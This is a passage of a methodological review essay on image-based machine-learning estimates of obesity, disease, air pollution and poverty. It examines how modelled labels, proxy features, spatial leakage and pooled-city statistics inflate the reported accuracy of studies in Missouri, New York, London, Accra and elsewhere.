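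In a later study of Missouri, *Geospatial Modeling of Deep Neural Visual Features for Predicting Obesity Prevalence*, Dahu, Khan and colleagues (2024) report a much higher R² of 0.93. They extracted features from 63,592 satellite image tiles covering 1,052 tracts and used a spatial lag model, which predicts each tract's rate partly from the rates of neighbouring tracts. Obesity labels in Missouri are strongly clustered, so an unknown part of the 0.93 comes from the neighbours' labels. They included no socioeconomic data and recommend adding them in future work.

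Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Analysis of Built Environment Imagery and Neighborhood Obesity in US Cities*, compared images with demographics as predictors of obesity. They processed 94,498 satellite images and 670,860 street images for 14,413 tracts in 94 cities, with obesity labels from the 2023 release of PLACES. Their demographic model had six variables: the proportions of male, Black and Hispanic residents, median age, the share of residents without a high-school education, and median household income.

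The model using only images had an R² of 0.525, the model using only the six demographic variables had 0.572, and the model using both had 0.711. Adding three published deprivation indices to the demographic model raised its R² to 0.632, and adding images as well raised it to 0.745. Chen and colleagues conclude that the images make "an independent contribution" to explaining obesity.

Those figures exclude differences between cities that the variables do not explain. With a separate baseline level of obesity for each city, the six demographic variables reach an R² of 0.901, and adding images raises it only to 0.917. The images add about 0.14 to R² without the city baselines and less than 0.02 with them. Most of their apparent contribution therefore overlaps with information about which city a tract is in.

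This fits the way CDC makes the labels, which include state and county terms. The image features could have supplied some of that regional information, but this is an inference from the published figures, since the study did not test whether its features identify cities. The remaining gain of less than two points could also come from demographics. Six summary variables cannot reproduce 208 population categories, and they date from 2019, while the 2023 labels use 2010 population counts. Old housing might still reflect the 2010 population.

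Chen and colleagues suggest that clusters of errors on their city maps could indicate unusual local conditions, such as targeted health programmes. The labels cannot support that use because they exclude local programmes. If a programme succeeded in one part of a city, neither the label nor a model trained on it would reflect the success. They also present their findings as support for walkable streets and green space. There may be good evidence for those policies, but a tract-level PLACES label does not directly measure their effects.

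### Nine diseases and 228 census variables

*Observing Health Outcomes Using Remote Sensing Imagery and Geo-Context Guided Visual Transformer* provides the clearest comparison. Li, DeSouza and colleagues (2026) predicted PLACES rates for nine conditions, including diabetes, stroke, depression and obesity, using aerial images centred on 14,330 areas from the redlining maps of 138 cities. Their model could also take 228 census variables in ten groups, such as income, housing, race and age.

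Across the nine conditions, their image-only model had a mean R² of 0.41. The mean was 0.83 with census data alone and 0.85 with both. Two other types of model reached 0.80 and 0.81 with census data alone, so the high census-only result does not depend on one model design. Li and colleagues describe the average contribution of images as modest when the full set of census data is available.

| Study and outcome | Images alone | Demographic data alone | Both |
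|---|---|---|---|
| Maharana and Nsoesie, obesity | 0.65 | not tested | not tested |
| Dahu and colleagues, obesity | 0.93, including neighbouring tracts' rates | not tested | not tested |
| Chen and colleagues, obesity | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Chen and colleagues, with city baselines | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Li and colleagues, mean of nine conditions | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The table gives R² against labels that CDC calculated. None of the figures measures accuracy against the true disease rate in a tract.

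Images helped more when Li and colleagues withheld most of the census data. Adding images to income variables raised the mean R² from 0.66 to 0.75, and adding them to residency variables raised it from 0.09 to 0.46. The researchers see this as an advantage for places with incomplete records. In the United States, however, the CDC already publishes estimates for about 72,000 tracts, and producing the labels requires detailed population counts. The model would be most useful in a country without such counts, but anyone using it there would have to assume that the US relationships between appearance, population and disease still hold.

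Li and colleagues tried to avoid circularity by dropping asthma, high cholesterol and tooth loss, because these could be directly correlated with environmental, socioeconomic or demographic factors. They kept nine conditions they describe as based on professional medical evaluations. But the PLACES labels for those conditions come from the same demographic method, applied to diagnoses that people report by telephone, so choosing different diseases from PLACES does not remove the circularity.

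Their image-only model predicted depression better than any other condition, with an R² of 0.61. The researchers suggest that visual features of the living environment may matter more for depression than for the other conditions. Regional differences could also explain the result, because the labels include state and county terms and the images cover 44 states. Comparing tracts within the same county would help distinguish the two explanations.

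Clinical writing does not always mention how researchers obtained their labels. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Risk Stratification in Obesity Care* (2026), a review of methods for treating obesity, says recent work with satellite and street images demonstrates the "maturity" of the approach. It describes researchers linking images to obesity data from surveys or health records. Readers could easily assume that the tract figures were measured, but in the studies above, another model produced them.

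### Regressions on calculated outcomes

Many researchers use images to estimate the effect of a street feature on health, which raises a further statistical problem when the health data are small-area estimates. In *The Use of Small Area Estimates in Place-Based Health Research*, Kong and Zhang (2020) use the 500 Cities data to warn that researchers who do not understand how these estimates are made may fit inappropriate models or misread the results. CDC refers PLACES users to the article for a fuller discussion of regressions.

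The reason is visible in the formula for a regression coefficient. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether crosswalks, X, reduce obesity, and controls for a set of demographic variables. The coefficient on crosswalks is

β = Cov(L, X̃) / Var(X̃)

where X̃ is the part of X that the demographic variables cannot predict. If those variables reproduce CDC's calculation completely, nothing in L remains for X̃ to explain. The coefficient is then zero, even if crosswalks greatly reduce obesity in reality.

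In practice, the controls usually summarise CDC's inputs imperfectly. A researcher might control for the percentage of white residents, while CDC used eight racial or ethnic categories. The coefficient on crosswalks can then reflect any association between crosswalks and the missing demographic detail. Crosswalks could therefore appear beneficial or harmful, and a large sample would make the estimate look more precise without making it more meaningful.

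Ogburn and colleagues demonstrate the general problem in *A Warning About Using Predicted Values From Regression Models for Epidemiologic Inquiry*. They use simulations and observational data to show that replacing a measured outcome with a predicted one can bias an estimated effect in any direction, whether or not the true effect is zero. They accept that predictions can be useful for description. *A Warning about Using Predicted Values to Estimate Descriptive Measures* (Ross, Keil and colleagues, 2023) adds that combining individual predictions into a population figure can also cause problems.

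### Crosswalks and inactivity in New York

A prominent critique of street-view health research has the same weakness. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2024) examined whether image data could mislead a city that wants to reduce obesity and diabetes. Their paper, *Impact on Public Health Decision Making by Utilizing Big Data*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Utilizing big data without domain knowledge impacts public health decision-making*.

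The researchers collected 2.02 million Street View images of New York City, taken in four directions at points 20 metres apart. Google's image-labelling service gave each image a score for "sidewalk" and "zebra crossing", and the researchers counted a feature as present if its score exceeded 0.8. They then calculated the share of sampled points with each feature in each of 1,970 tracts.

The correlation between the sidewalk results and the city's own map was only 0.214 across the city. It ranged from 0.327 to 0.386 in four of the five boroughs and was not statistically significant in Brooklyn. In the tracts with the largest discrepancies, the service had labelled the edges of highways, bridges and car parks as sidewalks, and had missed real sidewalks obscured by vehicles, building work or tree shade.

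Part of the discrepancy comes from the definitions. The image measure is the share of street points where a sidewalk is visible, while the city measure is the area of sidewalk divided by the area of the tract. A tract with sidewalks on every street and a large park in the middle would score 100% on the first measure and low on the second, so even a perfect detector would not reach a correlation of 1. The service does make errors on individual images, but the correlation of 0.214 probably makes its sidewalk detection look worse than it is. The study did not make a similar comparison for crosswalks, on which its best-known results depend.

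The researchers then used a mediation model, which divides the association between a cause and an outcome into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. The street feature was the supposed cause, physical inactivity the intermediate variable, or mediator, and obesity or diabetes the outcome. If a is the effect of crosswalks on inactivity, b the effect of inactivity on disease, and c′ the remaining direct effect, then in a linear model

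total effect = c′ + a × b

For crosswalks and obesity, the total effect was −1.11 and the part through inactivity was −0.682 × 3.60 ≈ −2.46. For diabetes, the figures were −0.153 and −1.96. Sidewalks had no significant total effect on either disease, although the path through inactivity was again significant.

To compare policies, the researchers divided tracts into three equal groups by each variable and calculated what would happen if a tenth of the tracts in the two worse groups matched the average of the best group. Lowering inactivity this way would reduce obesity 4.17 times as much as the same change for crosswalks, and diabetes 17.2 times as much. The diabetes ratio is larger mainly because the estimated total effect of crosswalks on diabetes was close to zero, while the coefficients for inactivity were fairly similar, at 3.60 for obesity and 2.88 for diabetes.

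The figures for inactivity, obesity and diabetes come from PLACES. CDC calculated them from the same demographic inputs, so they would rise and fall together across tracts even if inactivity had no effect on weight. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues controlled for socioeconomic status, age, sex, and the shares of white and Hispanic residents. CDC's formula has finer racial categories than these controls, which do not distinguish Black from Asian residents, for example.

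If two tracts matched on all the controls but had different proportions of the remaining demographic groups, that difference might, for example, raise the calculated inactivity rate by 5 points and the calculated obesity rate by 8. A regression comparing the tracts would then attribute 8 / 5 = 1.6 points of obesity to each point of inactivity, although the survey had measured neither variable there. Some of the reported mediation could arise in this way. The published confidence intervals, 3.84 to 4.55 for obesity and 14.4 to 21.3 for diabetes, do not account for this possibility.

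The study's coefficients also give reason for doubt. Rearranging the formula for the total effect gives a direct effect of c′ = −1.11 + 2.46 = 1.35 for obesity and about 1.81 for diabetes. If these effects were causal, crosswalks would increase both diseases through routes other than inactivity. Missing demographic information seems a more plausible explanation than harm from crosswalks, though the published figures do not prove it.

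A researcher could check for the effect of shared inputs by repeating the analysis with the share of adults without health insurance as the outcome. PLACES also estimates this share, and inactivity is unlikely to affect it much. If inactivity still appeared to mediate the relationship strongly, the shared demographic inputs would be the likely reason.

Inactivity may well contribute to obesity and diabetes, and the researchers cite earlier studies to support that part of their model, but PLACES cannot show how large the contribution is in a particular tract. A city also could not choose directly between the two simulated policies, because it can build a crosswalk but can only try to persuade residents to exercise. The ratios of 4.17 and 17.2 compare equal statistical changes and do not account for cost or feasibility. The objection about PLACES does not affect the sidewalk comparison, which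 does not use those estimates.

### Street features and patient records

Medical records avoid this kind of circularity because a diagnosis belongs to a particular patient. Nguyen, Belnap and colleagues (2022), in *Google Street View Images as Predictors of Patient Health Outcomes, 2017–2019*, linked 1.4 million street images from Utah to the records of 938,085 adults in urban areas. Their networks detected five features: greenery, crosswalks, single-lane roads, overhead wires, and buildings other than detached single-family homes. The networks' accuracy on images labelled by people ranged from 82% for building type to 97% for crosswalks.

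The analysis compared patients in tracts with the most and the least of each feature, adjusting for age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, religious affiliation, marital status, insurance and an index of area deprivation. Patients in tracts with the greenest streets had 10% less diabetes, 10% less obesity and 16% less hypertension than those in tracts with the least green streets, but 17% more substance use disorders. More overhead wires were associated with 9% to 10% more diabetes and 4% to 5% more obesity.

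Demographics can still confound these associations, even though the outcome is not calculated from them as it is in PLACES. The records do not include individual income, and people on green streets may be richer than their area's deprivation index indicates. Race was recorded only as white or non-white. People also choose where to live, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have an undiagnosed condition. The study is therefore stronger evidence that visible features are associated with illness than that changing them would improve health.

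Its result for crosswalks differs from the one in New York. Hypertension was 7% to 9% more common among Utah patients in areas with more crosswalks, and crosswalks were only weakly associated with the other conditions. In New York, tracts with more crosswalks had lower calculated rates of obesity and diabetes. The two places differ in many respects, and most of Utah's crosswalks are in the urban core, so the contrast doesn't disprove the New York association. Repeating the New York analysis with patient records would be a much better test. Death records, like patient records, aren't calculated from demographics, and researchers have used them to train a model of county mortality.

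Where records are unavailable, health departments can still use more local information in their estimates. Drexel University's *Borrowing Information from Neighbors* describes a method that combines a neighbourhood's data with data from nearby neighbourhoods and from earlier or later years. It can also include age and poverty. Labels made this way could reflect a local health problem that demographics do not predict. However, this smoothing would also make the labels of adjacent areas more alike, so an image model could score well by recognising the district. Researchers would need to test such a model on whole districts excluded from both training and label smoothing.

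## Pollution estimates trained on models of roads and density

Monitors measure air pollution directly, but most cities have too few of them to train an image model. *AQIFormer* (Kathalkar and Chaudhari, 2025) reports about 800 monitoring stations across more than 4,000 Indian cities. A neural network that maps a city street by street needs tens of thousands of labelled images. The large mapping studies therefore take their labels from an existing pollution model, which provides an estimate for every point in the city.

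Many of these models are land-use regressions. Researchers measure pollution at a limited number of sites and fit an equation such as

concentration = b₀ + b₁ × traffic nearby + b₂ × distance to industry + b₃ × population density + …

They then use the equation to estimate pollution everywhere without a monitor. A dispersion model instead starts from the sources and calculates how wind and buildings spread the emissions from each road.

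In *What you see is what you breathe*, Suel, Sorek-Hamer and colleagues (2022) used estimates from both types of model as labels for two pollutants. Nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) is a gas that, in cities, comes largely from traffic. PM2.5 (particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres) has more sources and travels further.

| City and model | Main inputs | Correlation with measured NO₂ | Correlation with measured PM2.5 |
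|---|---|---|---|
| London, dispersion | distance to roads by type, how buildings enclose the street, weather | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| New York, land-use regression | traffic density, bus routes, paved surface, building space, industrial sites, boilers | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Vancouver, land-use regression | vehicle density, commercial areas, elevation, population density | 0.86 | 0.33 |

These labels are circular, like the CDC's disease rates. But traffic exhaust is a major source of NO₂, so a network that detects busy roads is detecting a cause of the pollution, unlike one that predicts diabetes rates by recovering a tract's age and racial make-up.

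The labels still omit a lot. The inputs listed for Vancouver include vehicle counts but not engine types, so a street full of old diesel buses would have the same label as a street with as many electric buses if all other inputs matched.

### London, New York and Vancouver

Suel and colleagues collected nearly 820,000 Street View images at about 205,000 points. They joined the four images from each point into one strip and trained a separate convolutional network for each pollutant. The table shows R² for NO₂, first against the labels and then against monitors.

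| City | Labels, trained in the same city | Labels, trained in the other two | Monitors, trained in the same city | Monitors, trained in the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| New York | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Vancouver | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

For PM2.5, the networks scored 0.33 to 0.71 against the labels in the city they were trained on and zero to 0.22 in a new one. The researchers had expected PM2.5 to be harder to estimate because much of it drifts in from sources outside the city, which street photographs don't show.

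The impressive monitor figures come from very few sites. London had eight for NO₂, and with that many, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.53 to 0.98. The results list 47 sites for New York and four for Vancouver, but the methods section reverses those counts. If Vancouver had only four sites, they would be too few to support either figure reported for it, 0.95 or 0.00.

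These R² values are also squared correlations, so a constant error does not affect them. In New York, the locally trained network's estimates averaged 26 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) below the monitor readings, which averaged 54. A city could use such estimates to rank streets, but not to decide which streets break a legal limit.

Some of the accuracy within cities may come from the way the researchers divided their data. They placed points 100 metres apart, but the NO₂ labels covered squares 200 metres wide, so about four points could share a label. They then chose three-quarters of the points at random for training. If all four points in a square have images, the chance that at least one of a test point's three neighbours is in the training set is

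1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98

As in the 2019 study of London postcodes, some of a network's accuracy could come from recognising the surroundings and returning a label it had already learned. This is inferred from the design, and the size of the effect is unknown. Shared labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the PM2.5 labels covered 100-metre squares and results for PM2.5 were nearly as good in London and New York. But neighbouring squares often have similar values, so choosing test points at random makes the task easier for PM2.5 too.

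Training on two cities and testing on the third removes this advantage, and accuracy fell sharply. The fall has at least two other causes. Cities differ in how their streets look and in what pollutes them, and their pollution levels barely overlapped. A network trained on New York and Vancouver had mostly seen NO₂ labels below 40 µg/m³, so it gave London values in that range too, although London's labels mostly lay between 20 and 60. Suel and colleagues corrected the level afterwards with

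y′ = x̄ + (y − ȳ) × (σₓ / σᵧ)

where y is the estimate, ȳ and σᵧ are the average and spread of the estimates, and x̄ and σₓ are those of the target city's labels. This cut the typical error in London from 21.4 to 12.1 µg/m³. It requires knowing the average and spread of pollution in the new city, and it leaves the ranking of streets unchanged.

Conventional methods have the same weakness. Suel and colleagues cite a land-use regression from Vancouver that reached an R² of 0.51 in Victoria, another Canadian city, and 0.33 in Seattle.

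### The same roads in Accra and Hong Kong

Cities without their own pollution model need image estimates most. Suel and colleagues tested this use by training on all three cities together and comparing the estimates with field measurements in Hong Kong and Accra, Ghana. For NO₂, R² was 0.21 at 97 sites in Hong Kong and 0.06 at 35 sites in Accra. For PM2.5, it was close to zero in both cities.

The maps nevertheless look plausible, with high values along major roads and in the city centres, so an official looking only at a map would have no reason to doubt it. The networks evidently still detected roads and density, but these were much poorer guides to pollution in these cities. Hong Kong has higher pollution towards the mainland, and the photographs do not show what lies upwind. In Accra, people burn wood and charcoal for cooking, many run diesel generators during power cuts, and Saharan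 dust arrives every winter.

### Why pooling cities raises the score

*A Deep Learning Approach for Meter-Scale Air Quality Estimation in Urban Environments* (Sorek-Hamer, von Pohle and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar method to satellite images with a resolution of 2.5 metres. It used estimates from land-use regressions in London, Vancouver and Los Angeles as training labels. On held-out squares from the same cities, the predictions explained 91% of the variance in the NO₂ labels and 87% in the PM2.5 labels.

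The NO₂ labels' correlation with ground monitors ranged from 0.78 in Vancouver to 0.1 in London, where the labels explained only 1% of the variance in monitor readings. A network can reproduce a formula accurately even if the formula is wrong. The London figure is uncertain because the study lists only seven suitable NO₂ monitors there, so it is weak evidence against the labels, but it doesn't validate them.

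Pooling the cities also raised the 91%, because cities with very different averages add variation that is easy to predict. The average NO₂ label was 41.0 µg/m³ in London, 37.8 in Los Angeles and 8.1 in Vancouver. A network that recognised only the city, and always returned that city's average, would explain

variance between cities / (variance between cities + variance within cities) ≈ 149 / (149 + 48) ≈ 0.76

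This rough calculation uses the published averages and errors, weights each city by its number of images, and assumes that values within each city follow a bell curve. On those assumptions, a model could explain about three-quarters of the variance without any information about streets.

The study's normalised errors, which are the typical error divided by the range of the middle half of the labels, show the same effect without these assumptions. They were 0.48 in Los Angeles, 0.55 in London and 0.99 in Vancouver, but 0.17 for the three cities together. The pooled figure is lower because that range was wider, not because the errors in µg/m³ were smaller.

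The comparison with monitors has the same problem. The study reports an R² of 0.86 for PM2.5 and 0.43 for NO₂ across all the cities. By a similar calculation, differences between city averages alone would account for about 77% of the variation among the 33 PM2.5 monitors. An agency that wants to compare streets within one city should therefore ask how accurate the estimates are within that city.

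Sorek-Hamer and colleagues kept only New York out of training. The typical NO₂ error there was 20.2 µg/m³, compared with 4.2 to 6.6 in the training cities, and exceeded the range containing the middle half of New York's labels. The researchers say the network performed well there, which is hard to reconcile with these NO₂ figures.

The network clearly underestimated pollution over Central Park, in the middle of Manhattan. Each input covers a square only 100 or 200 metres wide, and at that scale trees in Manhattan look much like trees outside the city. The network had apparently associated greenery with clean air because green places in the training cities are usually far from traffic.

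To correct this, the researchers propose adding night-time light, which had a correlation of 0.64 with the PM2.5 labels across New York. The lights around the park would raise its estimate by giving the model a better proxy for density, but the model would still not detect particles in the air above the grass.

### Cameras next to monitors in Accra

Researchers can avoid modelled labels by photographing a street while they measure its air. Nathvani, Vishwanath and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond here and now*, did this in Accra for 15 months. Ten sites had cameras and instruments throughout, and another 135 had them for a week each. The cameras took a picture every five minutes, and the researchers paired 1.6 million images with PM2.5 readings taken within 30 seconds.

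Two kinds of model were trained to place each image in one of 11 pollution ranges. One was a convolutional network that used the whole picture, and the other used only counts of objects, such as cars, people, market umbrellas and rubbish. The baseline for both used no images, only the distribution of pollution in the training data.

When both models were trained and tested at the same site, the network predicted the correct range for 30% to 55% of images, and the object model did so for 15% to 25%. The network was much more accurate during the Harmattan, the season of Saharan dust, when photographs are redder and hazier (58%, against 35% at other times). Across the ten sites, it was generally more accurate where redness and PM2.5 were more closely correlated. The network therefore relied partly on the visible effect of particles on light, which is about the most direct sign of pollution a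 camera can record.

The object model relied most on vehicles, people and umbrellas. Vehicles are a source of pollution, while umbrellas mark busy markets with traffic and roadside cooking. Rubbish on the ground also helped predict pollution, although it isn't a source. Nathvani and colleagues suggest that rubbish partly indicated the time of day, because the detector found it more easily in daylight. Training on measured pollution removes the circularity, but a model can still use proxies.

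The networks lost most of their accuracy at sites outside their training data. Those trained at one permanent site and tested at another beat the baseline by an average of only 0.9 percentage points. Training on about a million images from nine permanent sites and testing on the tenth also gave results close to the baseline. Training on about 100,000 images from some 120 of the one-week sites worked better. That network beat the baseline at new sites, where it predicted the exact range for 17.5% of images and came within one range for 47.5%.

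A city with a limited budget should apparently move its cameras between sites. Judging by the study's design, the gap between old and new sites may also overstate how well the network would do at a familiar site in future, because the researchers drew the same-site test images at random. A test image could have been taken five minutes before or after a training image, in almost identical haze.

These results can't be compared directly with the R² values from London or New York, because Nathvani and colleagues estimated pollution in a single minute from a single picture, which is considerably harder than estimating an annual average. *How to predict on-road air pollution based on street view images*, by Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2024), provides a closer comparison. They fitted sensors to 314 taxis in Guangzhou, China, for two months and calculated the median pollution in 4,617 squares, each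 200 metres wide. Their best model used the shares of road, sky, trucks and other categories in street images, and explained 11% of the variation in NO₂, 9% in PM2.5 and 23% in nitric oxide, a gas in fresh exhaust.

The labels are only one possible reason for the large gap between this result and the 52% to 75% on modelled NO₂ labels. Taxi readings contain noise that a smooth modelled map does not, and pixel shares discard detail that a network trained on whole images could use. Images have also done better with measured labels elsewhere. *Advancing Air Pollution Exposure Models with Open-Vocabulary Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation* (Yuan, Kerckhoffs and colleagues, 2025) describes a bicycle survey in Blacksburg, Virginia, where segmented street images predicted soot and particle counts about as well as conventional land-use regression.

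### What images add to traffic data

Yuan and colleagues' study in Amsterdam measured how much street images add to pollution estimates when a city already has good traffic data. Over ten months, two Google cars took 5.7 million measurements of NO₂, black carbon (soot) and ultrafine particles. The researchers averaged these over 50-metre road segments and fitted land-use regressions with traffic counts, land use and population density. They then added features from 370,000 street images. They used a segmentation model to measure the share of pixels in each category, and a detector that finds any object named in text to count items such as chimneys and traffic lights.

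Adding the images raised R² by at most 0.05 and reduced the average error by up to about 10%. When the researchers removed traffic counts from the regressions, the gain in R² from adding images rose to between 0.02 and 0.08 for NO₂, tested against independent monitoring tubes. Much of the information in the images overlapped with the traffic counts, so images would be more useful in a city that doesn't count its traffic.

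Some of the features that the linear models selected are indirect cues to pollution. In the Amsterdam street images, walls were associated with more pollution, probably because many of them line tunnels and highways. Grass was also associated with more pollution, since it often appears in street images as the verge of a busy highway. Sorek-Hamer and colleagues' network, which used satellite images, associated greenery with clean air instead.

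Chimneys may be an exception to the overlap with traffic. They were associated with more soot and ultrafine particles, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that they indicate wood burning in homes, for which the city has no register. If so, the images captured a pollution source missing from the conventional model. But the researchers could not tell whether any chimney was in use, and chimneys might also indicate older or denser housing.

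Unlike an old street photograph, video can record traffic as it passes. Ibrahim and Lyons (2025), in *Transforming CCTV cameras into NO2 sensors at city scale for adaptive policymaking*, counted vehicles in 133 million frames from about 900 London traffic cameras. They combined the counts with weather and distance to industry, and trained a network on hourly NO₂ sensor readings. They acknowledge that the cameras are mostly on busy roads, so the estimates may not represent the rest of the city.

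They also argue that restricting trucks to the night may move pollution into the morning rush, because their statistical model associates truck traffic with NO₂ up to five hours later. But the method tests only whether past traffic helps to forecast NO₂, not whether it causes the increase. Similarly, their regression found higher NO₂ in boroughs inside London's Ultra Low Emission Zone, where drivers of older vehicles pay a charge. This does not show that the charge increases pollution, because the zone covers the dense centre, which was already polluted.

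### Weather, season and place in recent models

Several other models from 2025 use pollution measurements as labels, but they either receive information besides the image or are tested on images that closely resemble the training images. Kathalkar and Chaudhari's model assigned traffic scenes in Hyderabad to one of six official air-quality categories. It used views from the front and rear of a vehicle, along with temperature, humidity, season and whether it was day or night. Its accuracy was 90% with all these inputs and 61% with the images alone. Pollution in India varies greatly with the season, and the Hyderabad data came from only a few months, so the weather readings may have helped partly by indicating the month.

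The researchers then adapted the model to Nagpur using about 120 local images, 5% of the data there, and report 82% accuracy. They take this as evidence that the model learned general relationships between appearance and air quality. But the Nagpur test was easier than the 82% figure suggests. All the images came from daytime drives over four days in one January, and always choosing the most common category would have been 50% accurate. The team took a picture every 30 seconds, so if they chose the 120 at random, most test images were within several minutes' driving of one the model had trained on.

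*PM25Vision* (Yang, 2025) is a worldwide benchmark of 11,114 street images taken near 3,261 monitoring stations. The best of three standard networks reached an R² of 0.55. Each label is a daily value from a station up to five kilometres away, so it cannot represent differences between neighbouring streets. In describing the split, Yang does not say whether the training and test images came from different stations. As with Sorek-Hamer and colleagues' pooled cities, a network could also gain accuracy by recognising a generally polluted country from its vehicles or signs.

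In *Estimating Black Carbon Concentration from Urban Traffic Using Vision-Based Machine Learning*, Zakaria, Xu and colleagues (2025) report how the split between training and test data affected their results. They filmed traffic at four places in central Toronto while an instrument measured black carbon, collecting 124 minutes of data. Their model used weather and counts of moving and stopped vehicles in each lane. With a random split, it had an R² of 0.72. When they kept 15-minute blocks together and tested on later blocks, R² fell to 0.30. The typical error did not grow, so part of the fall reflects less variation in black carbon in the later blocks.

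Wind speed was the strongest predictor with the random split, but the model may have used it as a proxy for the place and day. The ranges of wind speed in the four recording sessions did not overlap, so a wind reading identified the session. The researchers attribute the predictive strength of wind speed to the way wind disperses soot, but average black carbon was higher in the two windier sessions (730 and 828 nanograms per cubic metre) than in the two calmer ones (391 and 502), which is the opposite of what dispersal would produce. The number of cars stopped in the nearest lane, another strong predictor, is much more directly connected to exhaust.

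### Roads, density and wealth as proxies

There is strong evidence that image models of pollution rely on roads and density. Those features are inputs to the labels, they dominate the predicted maps even in cities where the maps are wrong, and they overlap with traffic counts in Amsterdam. Suel and colleagues' heat maps also highlight roads, cars and densely built areas. Relying on these features is often reasonable for NO₂, because traffic produces it. A city choosing where to put ten new monitors could sensibly start with a predicted NO₂ map.

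The same map would be a poor way to judge a clean-air policy. If a city replaced its diesel buses with electric ones, the roads and buildings in next year's photographs would look the same, so the estimate would not change.

None of these pollution studies tested whether its estimates varied with income or racial make-up among places with equal traffic and density. The closest result is from Accra, where Nathvani and colleagues found similar accuracy in informal settlements, formal residential areas and business districts. Similar accuracy means the errors were of similar size, but it doesn't show which cues the estimates relied on. Street images contain plenty of information about income, so a pollution model could use it, but it is unknown whether any of these models does.

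If a pollution model relied on visible signs of wealth, the direction of its error would depend on where the rich live. Suppose a model is trained in a city where NO₂ is 40 µg/m³ in the poor centre and 20 in the rich suburbs. It could learn to predict 20 for streets with large gardens and new cars, and 40 for streets with neither. In a second city, the rich live in the centre, where traffic again keeps NO₂ at 40, and the poor live on the outskirts, where it is 20. The model would predict 20 for the centre and 40 for the outskirts.

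In symbols, let C be how central a place is, P its pollution and W its wealth, with P = aC and W = sC plus unrelated variation. Then

Cov(W, P) = s × a × Var(C)

Traffic raises pollution where roads are dense, but whether those areas are rich or poor varies between cities. The association between wealth and pollution is therefore negative in a city where the rich live outside the centre and positive in one where they live centrally, even though traffic causes the pollution in both.

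Both patterns plausibly exist. Zakaria and colleagues cite research showing that low-income and minority residents of US cities breathe more black carbon, and that Toronto neighbourhoods with more immigrants have higher exposure to ultrafine particles. In London, the 2019 study of twelve outcomes found that living environments were worse in the inner city, even in wealthy areas. A model that also uses roads and density would make a smaller mistake than the invented model, and training on cities of both kinds would weaken the wealth cue.

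A squared correlation would hide such a reversal because squaring removes the sign. In the invented second city, the correlation between the estimates and the true values is −1, which gives an R² of 1. Suel and colleagues' results for PM2.5 in Accra include a correlation of −0.12, which appears as an R² of 0.01. With 32 sites, that correlation is indistinguishable from zero, but a city testing an imported model should check the sign of the correlation before looking at its square.

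## Poverty maps that largely separate town from countryside

The pollution and health models above may use visible signs of wealth as a proxy for what they are meant to measure. A poverty map is meant to measure wealth itself, so the suspect proxies are urbanisation and infrastructure, seen in dense building, roads, metal roofs and electric light. Towns are usually richer than the countryside, so a model that can only tell the two apart may predict wealth well nationally but be little help to an agency choosing between villages.

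### From surveyed households to a map

The labels usually come from a household survey such as the Demographic and Health Surveys. Interviewers visit clusters of households, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood, and record what people own. Researchers then combine the answers into an asset index:

index = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Each a records whether a household has an item, and the weights w are chosen so that the index captures as much of the variation in ownership as possible. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) presents an index for Mexico built from twelve items, including a car, a refrigerator, internet access and electricity. This index captured 34% of the variation in ownership. Each cluster's label is the average index of its households.

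Some infrastructure is therefore part of the label. The Mexican index counts electricity. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) uses an index built from African surveys that counts the materials of floors, walls and roofs. A model that detects the power grid or metal roofs is thus partly detecting what the index counts. But two villages with electricity and metal roofs can have very different incomes, which these features would not show.

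To protect respondents, the surveys also shift each cluster's published location at random, by up to 2 kilometres in towns and usually up to 5 in the countryside. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (2025) gives a rural maximum of 10 kilometres. Researchers therefore use images several kilometres wide, and a model cannot match a label to particular houses. This design suggests that the shift obscures the condition of one hamlet's roofs much more than the extent of a built-up area.

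Tan and colleagues report that features learned from night-time brightness explained 55% to 75% of the variation in assets across five African countries in the 2016 study by Jean and colleagues. Newer systems often start from general-purpose image features instead. The 2025 study of satellite embeddings (ready-made numerical summaries of images) also links neighbouring clusters, because they tend to share roads and markets.

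### One model, tested within towns and within the countryside

Aiken and colleagues used surveys from ten countries to examine how much of this accuracy comes from separating urban from rural places. The label was an asset index in Colombia, Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines, and household income in the United States. In India it was a small-area estimate of consumption per person.

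They used the same image features everywhere. A shallow neural network with random filters, which nobody trains, converts each square kilometre of satellite imagery into about 4,000 numbers. The researchers averaged these over up to 100 squares per region and fitted a ridge regression, which chooses the weights β that minimise

Σ (wᵢ − xᵢβ)² + λ Σ βⱼ²

where wᵢ is a region's wealth and xᵢ its image features. The second term penalises large weights, so that the model does not use thousands of features to fit chance patterns. The researchers trained on a random 75% of regions, tested on the rest, and repeated this 100 times.

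Across whole countries, the average rank correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth was between 0.71 and 0.83. It was 0.51 to 0.74 within urban areas and 0.40 to 0.82 within rural areas. In every country, the urban correlation, the rural correlation or both were more than 0.09 below the national figure. The model ranked wealth more accurately within urban areas than within rural areas in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and less accurately in the other seven countries.

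Testing a model separately on towns and on villages exposes the proxy because it removes the difference between the two groups. Suppose a model can only distinguish towns from villages, and assigns each place the average wealth of its group. Its estimates could correlate strongly with actual wealth nationally, but every village would get the same estimate, so the model could not rank villages by wealth.

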